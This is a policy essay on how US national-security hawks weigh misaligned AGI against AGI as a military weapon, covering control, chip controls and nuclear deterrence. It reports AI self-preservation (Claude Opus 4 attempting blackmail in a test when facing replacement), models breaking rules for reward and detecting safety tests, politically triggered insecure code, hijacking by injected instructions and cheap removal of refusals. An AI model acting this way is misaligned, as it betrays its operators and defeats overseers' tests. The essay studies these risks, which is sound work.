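# Do national-security hawks treat misaligned AGI as a threat or as a weapon?

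## Who the hawks are and what misaligned AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Many of the Americans who think about military competition with China want the United States to build it first. Some of them also suspect that whoever builds AGI may be unable to control it. Fear of a rival's AGI gives a government reason to hurry, but if it also fears losing control of its own, it has a reason to test, slow down or talk to the rival. It might still judge that coming second would be worse.

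*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three dangers: the other side may win, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Strategists know the first two from earlier arms races. The third is new, and it is unclear how much it matters to people who have spent their careers on the other two.

### Four groups under one label

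A national-security hawk puts military strength and competition with a rival state, here mostly China, ahead of other policy aims. People with quite different jobs fit that description.

The most visible hawks are China-focused legislators. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), opened a hearing in June 2025 by calling AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025). A year later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks publicly worried that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*, 2026). The hawks also include members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress.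 In 2024 the commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme to acquire AGI, though only Congress could fund one.

Not everyone on a China committee is a hawk. Ro Khanna, who by 2026 was the top Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, has argued for a binding AI treaty between the United States and China (IANS, *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*, 2026).

Defence officials buy AI systems, write the rules for their use and answer for their failures, so they have to deal with unreliable systems whatever they think about AGI. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Some officials nevertheless believe AGI would speed up surveillance, military research and offensive hacking, TIME reported in *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. On this view, the first country to have AGI might find a way to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal.

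Think-tank analysts have no authority to give orders, and their views vary widely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies described AI as an arms race in the title of its January 2026 testimony to Mast's committee, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). A month earlier, a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), recommended starting from humility because no one knows whether AGI is possible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considered whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands.

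Some technology executives also argue in security terms, though they have products to sell and disagree with one another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, told the June 2025 hearing that America must control the flow of computing power to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips that provide this computing power, has complained that export controls would stunt its growth. On 1 December 2026, after an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Moolenaar called him "very naive about the challenge we face from China" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the race frame, the view that AI development is a contest with China that one side will win, to the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign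 threat. That is a reason to discount what executives say about China, though it does not show that they are wrong.

People also move between these groups. Mark Beall helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now works on government affairs for the AI Policy Network. He appeared beside Clark at the 2025 hearing.

### AGI, superintelligence and timing

Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the most competent humans. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House China committee, told the June 2025 hearing that AGI meets or exceeds human capabilities "and can take action without human intervention". The ability to act without intervention matters because a system could match a skilled person at every desk job and still act only on instruction, which would make it much less of a problem.

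Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice. Hawks often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, although the military argument depends mainly on superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) focuses on superintelligence because it offers the clearest case for a decisive advantage, a military lead so large that rivals can neither resist nor deter its holder. A country with AGI might instead gain mostly by spreading it through its economy, and other countries could keep up by doing the same.

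Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated arrival dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and a few researchers believe AGI is already here.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a simple example in which researchers trained an AI agent, a program that acts on its own in some environment, to collect a coin. The coin always lay in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

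The agent could still navigate, but it had learned to reach a particular place, while its makers wanted it to fetch a coin. As long as the coin stayed in that place, both goals would have earned the same score. Misalignment can also begin with a badly chosen target. In another experiment that the safety report describes, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

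Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The safety report reserves the term for severe cases, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

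Misalignment and loss of control are different problems. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. Humans could also lose control without misalignment, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, or a society might come to rely on AI for so many decisions that it could no longer take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. A defence planner who dismisses the idea of scheming AI could therefore still have reason to worry about loss of control.

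The safety report lists three conditions for the severe cases. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to use that capability, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, how many channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. Of the three conditions, armed forces decide only deployment for themselves, and the choice is uncomfortable because an AI with no access to anything important is safe but has little military use.

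Some defence analysts already use this vocabulary. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, described a misaligned AGI as one that operates against the intentions of its designers or operators. In an extreme case, he said, pursuing an objective could give it an incentive to resist being turned off.

Clark gave the House committee a more vivid version, describing a test in which Anthropic set Claude Opus 4 to work as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs it attempted blackmail. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experimental set-up and said that models from every major laboratory behave similarly under test. When Representative Neal Dunn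 asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark answered that a developer can build such a "sleeper agent" into an AI system and that it is very hard to find, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Evidence from outside the laboratory arrived in the summer of 2026, in incident reports from OpenAI, the evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Rendall and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward. Expert opinion on where this leads remains badly split, so hawks can find expert support whether or not they worry about loss of control. According to the safety report, some experts consider human extinction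 plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Four positions on AGI

Put the military promise and the danger of lost control together, and four positions are open to a hawk.

| Position | Belief | What a believer would fund or order |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as a weapon | The first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, and control is a solvable detail | A crash programme, with first call on chips and electricity and few checks on American developers |
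| AGI as a threat | It endangers the country that builds it as well as that country's rivals | Limits on American and foreign developers alike, and ways to verify them |
| AGI as both | Coming second is dangerous, and so is coming first without control | A fast programme with tests that can stop a release, and perhaps narrow talks with China |
| AGI as an ordinary tool | AI matters a great deal, but it will neither win a war outright nor escape its owners | Steady purchases, training and routine testing, with no special plan for AGI |

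Real people fit these categories imperfectly. Representative Ritchie Torres came close to the pure weapon position at the June 2025 hearing. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would likely become the superpower of the century. He spent the rest of his time on chips and electricity and did not discuss whether the winner could control what it had built.

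Khanna comes closest to treating misaligned AGI as a threat. In September 2026, he wrote to three Chinese AI companies that "neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," IANS reported. But even he wants American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese labs.

Beall holds that AGI is both a threat and a weapon. He told the committee that the United States is in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wants to win, and another towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of losing control of AI and of its use as a weapon. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* makes a similar pairing, advising government to look for pathways to a "wonder weapon" and to prepare for a loss-of-control scenario. Krishnamoorthi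 separated the two concerns less clearly. He showed the committee a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting a rogue AI army, then turned to China's push to dominate AGI, and then said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until it is known to be safe.

The ordinary-tool position is the easiest to overlook, because people who hold it can sound just like people who think AGI is a weapon. Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, described AI to the same hearing as a set of tools that help people make better judgements. He doubted that algorithms could find the perfect way to win a war and feared that Beijing might fool itself into thinking they could, but he worried more that America would not go fast enough. Moolenaar is harder to place, because his opening statement was about leadership in AI generally, which a person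 can want without having any view on AGI. Katzke and Futerman thought in late 2024 that this was the dominant attitude in American politics, with the aim of keeping a general technological lead over China rather than racing to superintelligence.

### What people say and what they do

Statements at hearings are weak evidence of what speakers believe. Anyone who wants something from a committee on competition with China has a motive to talk about winning, and Beall promised "American victory" before he spoke about humanity. But he drew the same distinction between two races for a different audience, in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, which the AI-safety organisation FAR.AI published. He probably holds the view, since he repeated it to listeners with opposite sympathies.

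Money, orders and bills are better evidence, but only if they distinguish one position from another. Support for export controls, the China hawks' favourite measure, does not. In November 2026 Moolenaar was pressing Congress to pass a bipartisan export-control law, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026). Someone who sees AGI as a weapon would vote for that law, and so would someone who sees it as an ordinary tool worth keeping from a rival. Someone who fears AGI itself might also vote for it, to slow at least one developer.

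The most telling measures are those that require American developers to spend time or money on keeping AI under control, and on these, action falls well short of talk. On the day Krishnamoorthi showed his film clip, he and Moolenaar introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian AI models. His AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values, was still in preparation. Clark called safety essential at that hearing, but when Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks for high-risk uses, Clark said it was too early and that the tests had to come first. He may well have been right about the order, but his answer left developers under no new obligation.

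What officials have done should be judged against what they had the power to do. Khanna has written to the director of national intelligence asking for an assessment of how well America could respond if it lost control of an advanced AI system, and a minority member can do little more than that alone. A worried president or committee chairman has less excuse for doing nothing.

The same test applies to people who talk of racing. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced, and someone convinced that AGI is a decisive weapon probably would not approve the sale. Congress has been no more decisive about the opposite danger, that AI could escape human control. It faced urgent warnings of this when it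 returned from recess in September 2026, as eNCA reported in *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), but its members could not agree on whether to intervene at all.

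## What "control" and "security" mean to hawks and to alignment researchers

At the June 2025 House hearing, Jack Clark talked about control in two senses. He called for American control over the flow of computing power to China, which is a matter of which country holds the chips. He also described Anthropic's blackmail test, which concerns whether a machine will accept its owners' decisions.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers and operators intend, mostly worry about the second. China hawks mostly mean the first, and military officers have a meaning of their own. All of them can agree that the United States must "keep control of AI" while meaning different things by it, and the word "security" causes the same confusion.

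### Four meanings of control

When hawks speak of controlling AI, they are usually thinking of a contest between states. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China has written that the United States and its allies still hold the chokepoints that will determine whether the CCP can achieve lasting leadership in AI. Judged by which country leads, the worst outcome is an obedient Chinese AGI, because Beijing could rely on it. An American AGI would still count as American even if it ignored its operators.

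Export controls are a legal tool for winning that contest. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes how they expanded in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, then extended the rules to more chips and chipmaking tools and to many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, though it later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under conditions. Such rules can limit a Chinese laboratory's computing power, but they cannot make any model, Chinese or American, easier to correct.

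For a military officer, control mostly means command authority, which determines who may order the use of a weapon and tries to ensure that nobody else can, most strictly with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models was partly about this kind of authority. Command authority presupposes a weapon that, like a missile, does not interpret its orders. An AI agent has to interpret them, and it may carry out a lawful order in a way that nobody in the chain of command wanted.

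Alignment researchers use "control" to mean people's ability to correct or stop the system itself. Researchers in a field called AI control look for ways to use AI systems safely even when the systems may be misaligned.

A government could have the leading laboratories on its soil, deny its rival chips and know exactly who can authorize an operation, yet still be unable to stop its own AI. Conversely, a terrorist group with an obedient model has control in the alignment researcher's sense, but that does little to make anyone else safer.

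### What security covers

Hawks use "security" broadly. In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, sends Americans' data to China, covertly shapes its answers to fit CCP propaganda, very probably copied American models, and appears to use advanced chips from an American supplier. The committee did not complain that the model disobeys its makers. Its complaint about propaganda is nearly the opposite, since Chinese law requires the model to answer that way.

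Inside an AI company, security more often means keeping a model's weights away from thieves. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. But guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Distillation does not require access to the weights, so the defence is to spot suspicious customers, and American investigators say the Chinese companies hid behind fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

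Governments have also begun to use "security" where they used to say "safety". On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

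His examples were all of people misusing AI. An alignment researcher could reasonably have wondered whether anyone would still check for AI that misbehaves on its own. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) accepted that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and said that the country must not ignore them. He had also told the institute to test models wherever they came from, open or closed.

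The AI Security Institute's later work mostly supports what Kyle said. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether an AI agent could copy itself onto new computers and keep running. In the summer of 2026 it was one of the bodies that reported incidents in which AI systems broke rules. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to cover risks from both criminals and disobedient models.

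In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name without adding "security". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that the centre would promote American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. His department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign adversaries' models.

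CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that autumn gives an idea of what it tests. Its staff compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). They found that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less money, a finding that could help sell American AI. DeepSeek also gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers on politically sensitive questions. So CAISI measures political bias, at least in Chinese models, even though the British institute has dropped it from its remit.

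CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from its user's task. Security testers call this hijacking and treat it as a vulnerability that attackers can exploit. The result would also interest alignment researchers, because the model is doing something its operator did not intend. CAISI's security tests can therefore produce evidence about alignment, even if CAISI never uses that word.

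### Theft without disobedience, and disobedience without theft

In July 2026, members of both parties from two House committees took part in a war game about what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had shown committee members the model in May, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

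If Chinese spies stole such a model, it would do for them what it does for Anthropic's customers, and the more reliably it followed instructions, the more damage they could do. The people guarding the weights would have failed, even if nothing was wrong with the model's alignment.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests would not stop thieves for long, because refusals can be removed once someone has the weights. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee wrote that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the newest model made by Zhipu, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees put the cost at an estimated $4,400 and reported that the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between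 3% and 6%.

In Clark's blackmail example, by contrast, Anthropic was testing its own model, and nobody had stolen anything. Better locks and more careful staff vetting would not have changed what the model did. Anthropic could find the problem only by testing the model's behaviour, and could reduce it only by changing the model or its permissions.

A misaligned model might also try to copy its own weights out of the building, and precautions against spies would provide some protection against that too. A hawk with no interest in alignment therefore has good reason to fund these precautions, though they would not help if the model did its damage from inside.

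### Finding 5 and the model with hidden behaviour

It is harder to classify a Chinese model that behaves well in most tests but badly in circumstances few people think to test. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. They announced the results in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Finding 5 of the committees' joint report is that the risks are increasing as Chinese models become more capable, while the models' behaviour and security properties can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

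As evidence, the committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject, according to Bot Mutiny. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had described this pattern a year earlier in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the client, and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. The descriptions had no bearing on the code the model had to write.

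Without any such description, 19% of the model's programs were vulnerable to attack. When the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. That is an increase of about 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing has banned, in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan.

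Another AI model graded all the responses. A person also scored 85 of them to check the grader, which was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Lawfare's commentators assumed that the cases CrowdStrike left out were less bad than the ones it reported. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix*, which covers four Chinese models and one American one, gives the result some support. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model did not do this, but a single model is weak evidence for a comparison between the two countries.

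To a hawk, this looks like sabotage, or at least like the sleeper agent Clark warned Dunn about. After testing Chinese models, Booz Allen, a large government contractor, concluded in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that the United States should ban those models from government and critical infrastructure.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training to that end might have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have made its code less secure, a kind of side effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike said it did not have enough information to know which explanation was right.

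The usual definition of misalignment refers to what developers and operators intend, so it does not settle the matter here, where the two may want different things. The American company running the model gets bad code whether DeepSeek planted the flaw or it is an accident. A planted flaw would fit the developer's intentions but not the company's, while an accidental one would fit neither.

The remedy depends on the cause, however. A ban on Chinese models would deal with sabotage. But if the flaw came from an accident of training, American models could have their own trigger words that nobody has looked for, a possibility CrowdStrike itself raises. The committees accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes. That would not fix the flaw in either case, because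 CrowdStrike tested the raw model without DeepSeek's app or servers, so the flaw was in the weights.

Ordinary evaluations may also be getting worse at finding hidden behaviour. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June 2026 report by the laboratory Neo Research, which found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect when they are being tested. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to detecting them nearly as often as American models. If this makes evaluations unreliable, it does so for American models too.

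The chairmen do not go that far. They write in their foreword that a company which adopts a model also takes on the influence of the people who trained it, and that increasingly "those developers answer to Beijing". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, trace where models come from, and evaluate Chinese models systematically. Systematic evaluation could catch accidents as well as sabotage, but the chairmen ask for it only for Chinese models. Finding 5 would fairly describe what alignment researchers fear about every frontier model if the reference to China were removed.

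### Why both camps back chip controls

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips. Few companies can make them, and officials can count them and block their export much more easily than they can track and restrict ideas or software. Anyone who wants to influence who builds the most capable AI will therefore be interested in chips.

Hawks want to slow China down and keep the United States ahead. Some alignment researchers want fewer developers at the frontier, and more time before any of them builds a system that people cannot correct. They also see chips as a way to enforce safety rules, an approach known as compute governance. Denying chips to China gives both camps part of what they want.

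Triolo traces much of American chip policy to the safety camp. Clark and other safety researchers identified computing power as a key factor in their 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Triolo writes in the Cairo Review that a general concern about misuse became a concern about China in particular around 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the AI-safety movement, was a major funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. Several of the think tank's former staff drove export controls under Biden.

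The shared vocabulary made the shift easier. "Controlling compute" can mean keeping dangerous AI out of everyone's hands until it is safe, or keeping it out of China's. In March 2025 Anthropic asked the White House for thorough testing of AI's national-security implications and for strict chip controls on countries such as China. Both requests could be endorsed by hawks who don't think about misalignment and by alignment researchers who don't care which country leads in AI.

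Triolo thinks this coalition has done serious damage. He argues that no safety rules can work worldwide without China, and that the controls have made China much less likely to take part while failing to stop Chinese companies from building advanced models. If Beijing believed that American companies were nearing AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. Triolo points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to win a race with China, though he warned in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

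This criticism should trouble alignment researchers more than hawks, since a hawk can do without a global safety agreement. But later evidence weakens one of Triolo's supporting claims, that China's leading AI companies had little or no connection with its military. IANS reported that the House committees found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required the use of DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. This does not prove that the companies are cooperating, since an army can download open weights without the developer's help, but it does show that civilian models become part of military projects.

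Amodei replies that a lead makes both safety and agreement easier to achieve. In a 2024 essay that Triolo quotes, he proposed that democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", partly by denying chips to their adversaries. They would then offer to share the benefits, until even their worst adversaries preferred accepting the bargain to competing. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he added that democracies could use the time gained to build AI more carefully. On whether the controls work, Clark said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. The House Select Committee on China similarly traces China's weaker chips and lagging models to weaknesses in its chipmaking equipment, but thinks gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from taking full advantage of that weakness.

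Amodei's argument depends on American developers having a real lead and using it to be cautious. Moolenaar and Garbarino now doubt the lead, at least in cybersecurity, where they write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind. Export controls also don't oblige American companies to slow down, and someone who sees AGI as a weapon would probably rather use the extra months to get further ahead.

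Hawks and alignment researchers disagree about open weights. Chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino want a national effort to build American open-weight models, so that companies such as Airbnb have an alternative to Chinese ones. That would give the United States more control over AI in the sense that matters to a China hawk. To someone worried about correcting AI, it looks like a loss of control, because a developer cannot recall or repair a model that other people have already copied. The chairmen make much the same point about Chinese models, which a user can download once, rename and pass on inside other products.

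## The argument that AGI is a decisive weapon

A legislator can vote to keep chips from China without having any view on AGI. A hawk who says that the United States must build AGI before China does needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. AGI is near.
2. It turns quickly into military superiority.
3. The first state to have it can hold its lead.
4. If the United States does not build it, a rival will.
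5. Whoever builds it will control it.

If all five claims are true, the United States has a strong reason to build AGI first. Few people state all five. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument from four assumptions in order to criticise it. It includes control in the assumption that "successfully controlling AGI" while competitors do not gives a state a decisive advantage, rather than listing it separately.

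They also show how the choice looks to someone who accepts the argument. Here is that choice with the United States and China as the players. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **US races** | US 4, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

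Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could come within three to five years if larger models keep improving at predictable rates, but that this is not a given. In the 2025 volume from Perry World House and RAND, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years off. A long wait would weaken the case for a crash programme but would not settle whether AGI is a decisive weapon.

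### Aschenbrenner's military case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AGI is a decisive weapon in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He first argues that superintelligence would give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, a century of military progress might take less than a decade.

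Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and stealth. If superintelligence fits a century of technological progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth about 20 to 30 ordinary years and give an advantage like the coalition's.

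He names several ways to turn that research into power. AI could hack well enough to cripple much of an adversary's military, direct drone swarms and robot armies, and invent new weapons of mass destruction. Robots could also build more robot factories, which would give the leading country millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones in addition to better designs.

Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Mouse-sized drones would cross enemy lines to find and sabotage nuclear weapons. Factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival might still launch.

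Most of this assumes a lead of a couple of years. But he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve AI at an accelerating rate, a process known as an intelligence explosion, because human-level systems might then be only months behind far superior ones. The first superintelligences might shut down a military with older technology by hacking alone, before their owner had built any new weapons.

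The Gulf War is a poor guide to a war with China, however, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's evidence on missile defence has a similar weakness. He points out that Israel, the United States and their allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel. That is an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have meant about three nuclear explosions.

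### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The political scientist James Fearon develops this objection in the Perry World House and RAND volume. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and even an enormous economic boom from AGI would not change that.

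Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. For military strength to matter most again, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

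A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The real odds would be harder to know, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate them reliably. He draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining the sensor data needed to track so many hidden targets may be more than any computer can do, and that the defender can make it even harder with decoys.

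A worried state has other countermeasures, and Fearon thinks it could use many of them without AGI of its own. It can isolate its nuclear command systems more rigorously from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them. A general can also choose a plan by tossing a coin in private, so that no AI could predict the choice, however intelligent it was.

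Fearon thinks leak-proof missile defence is even less likely. An attacker can use decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it worried about American missile defence. A state could also smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. Fearon notes that drug smugglers get huge volumes past border guards, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

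Hacking may be the most plausible route to disarmament, since it does not require the attacker to find every submarine. Fearon objects that cutting a country's command links would disable its weapons only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the country restored the links.

Rendall and colleagues object that a capability can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and they compare people speculating about superintelligent warfare to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks AGI might improve the odds that a first strike would succeed, set off an arms race to restore deterrence, and make a crisis more dangerous if each side feared the other would strike first.

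He objects to analysts crediting AGI with any power they like, which he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

Fearon's case is persuasive against the claim that AGI would let its owner overpower a nuclear state without serious losses. It is less reassuring about Taiwan, because nuclear weapons deter an invasion of the American mainland much better than they deter a war over an island that matters greatly to Beijing. Fearon says that AGI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He guesses that better targeting would favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground. Hacking might also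 make both sides less confident that any complicated operation would work. A hawk could therefore give up on global dominance and still want the better AI for a regional war.

### The time between an idea and a weapon

A brilliant design for a drone swarm has no military use until someone builds the drones and trains people to use them. According to Fearon, that takes thousands of small decisions by organisations whose members want different things, and AGI cannot eliminate their disagreements. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly concludes that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if armed forces integrated it into their capabilities.

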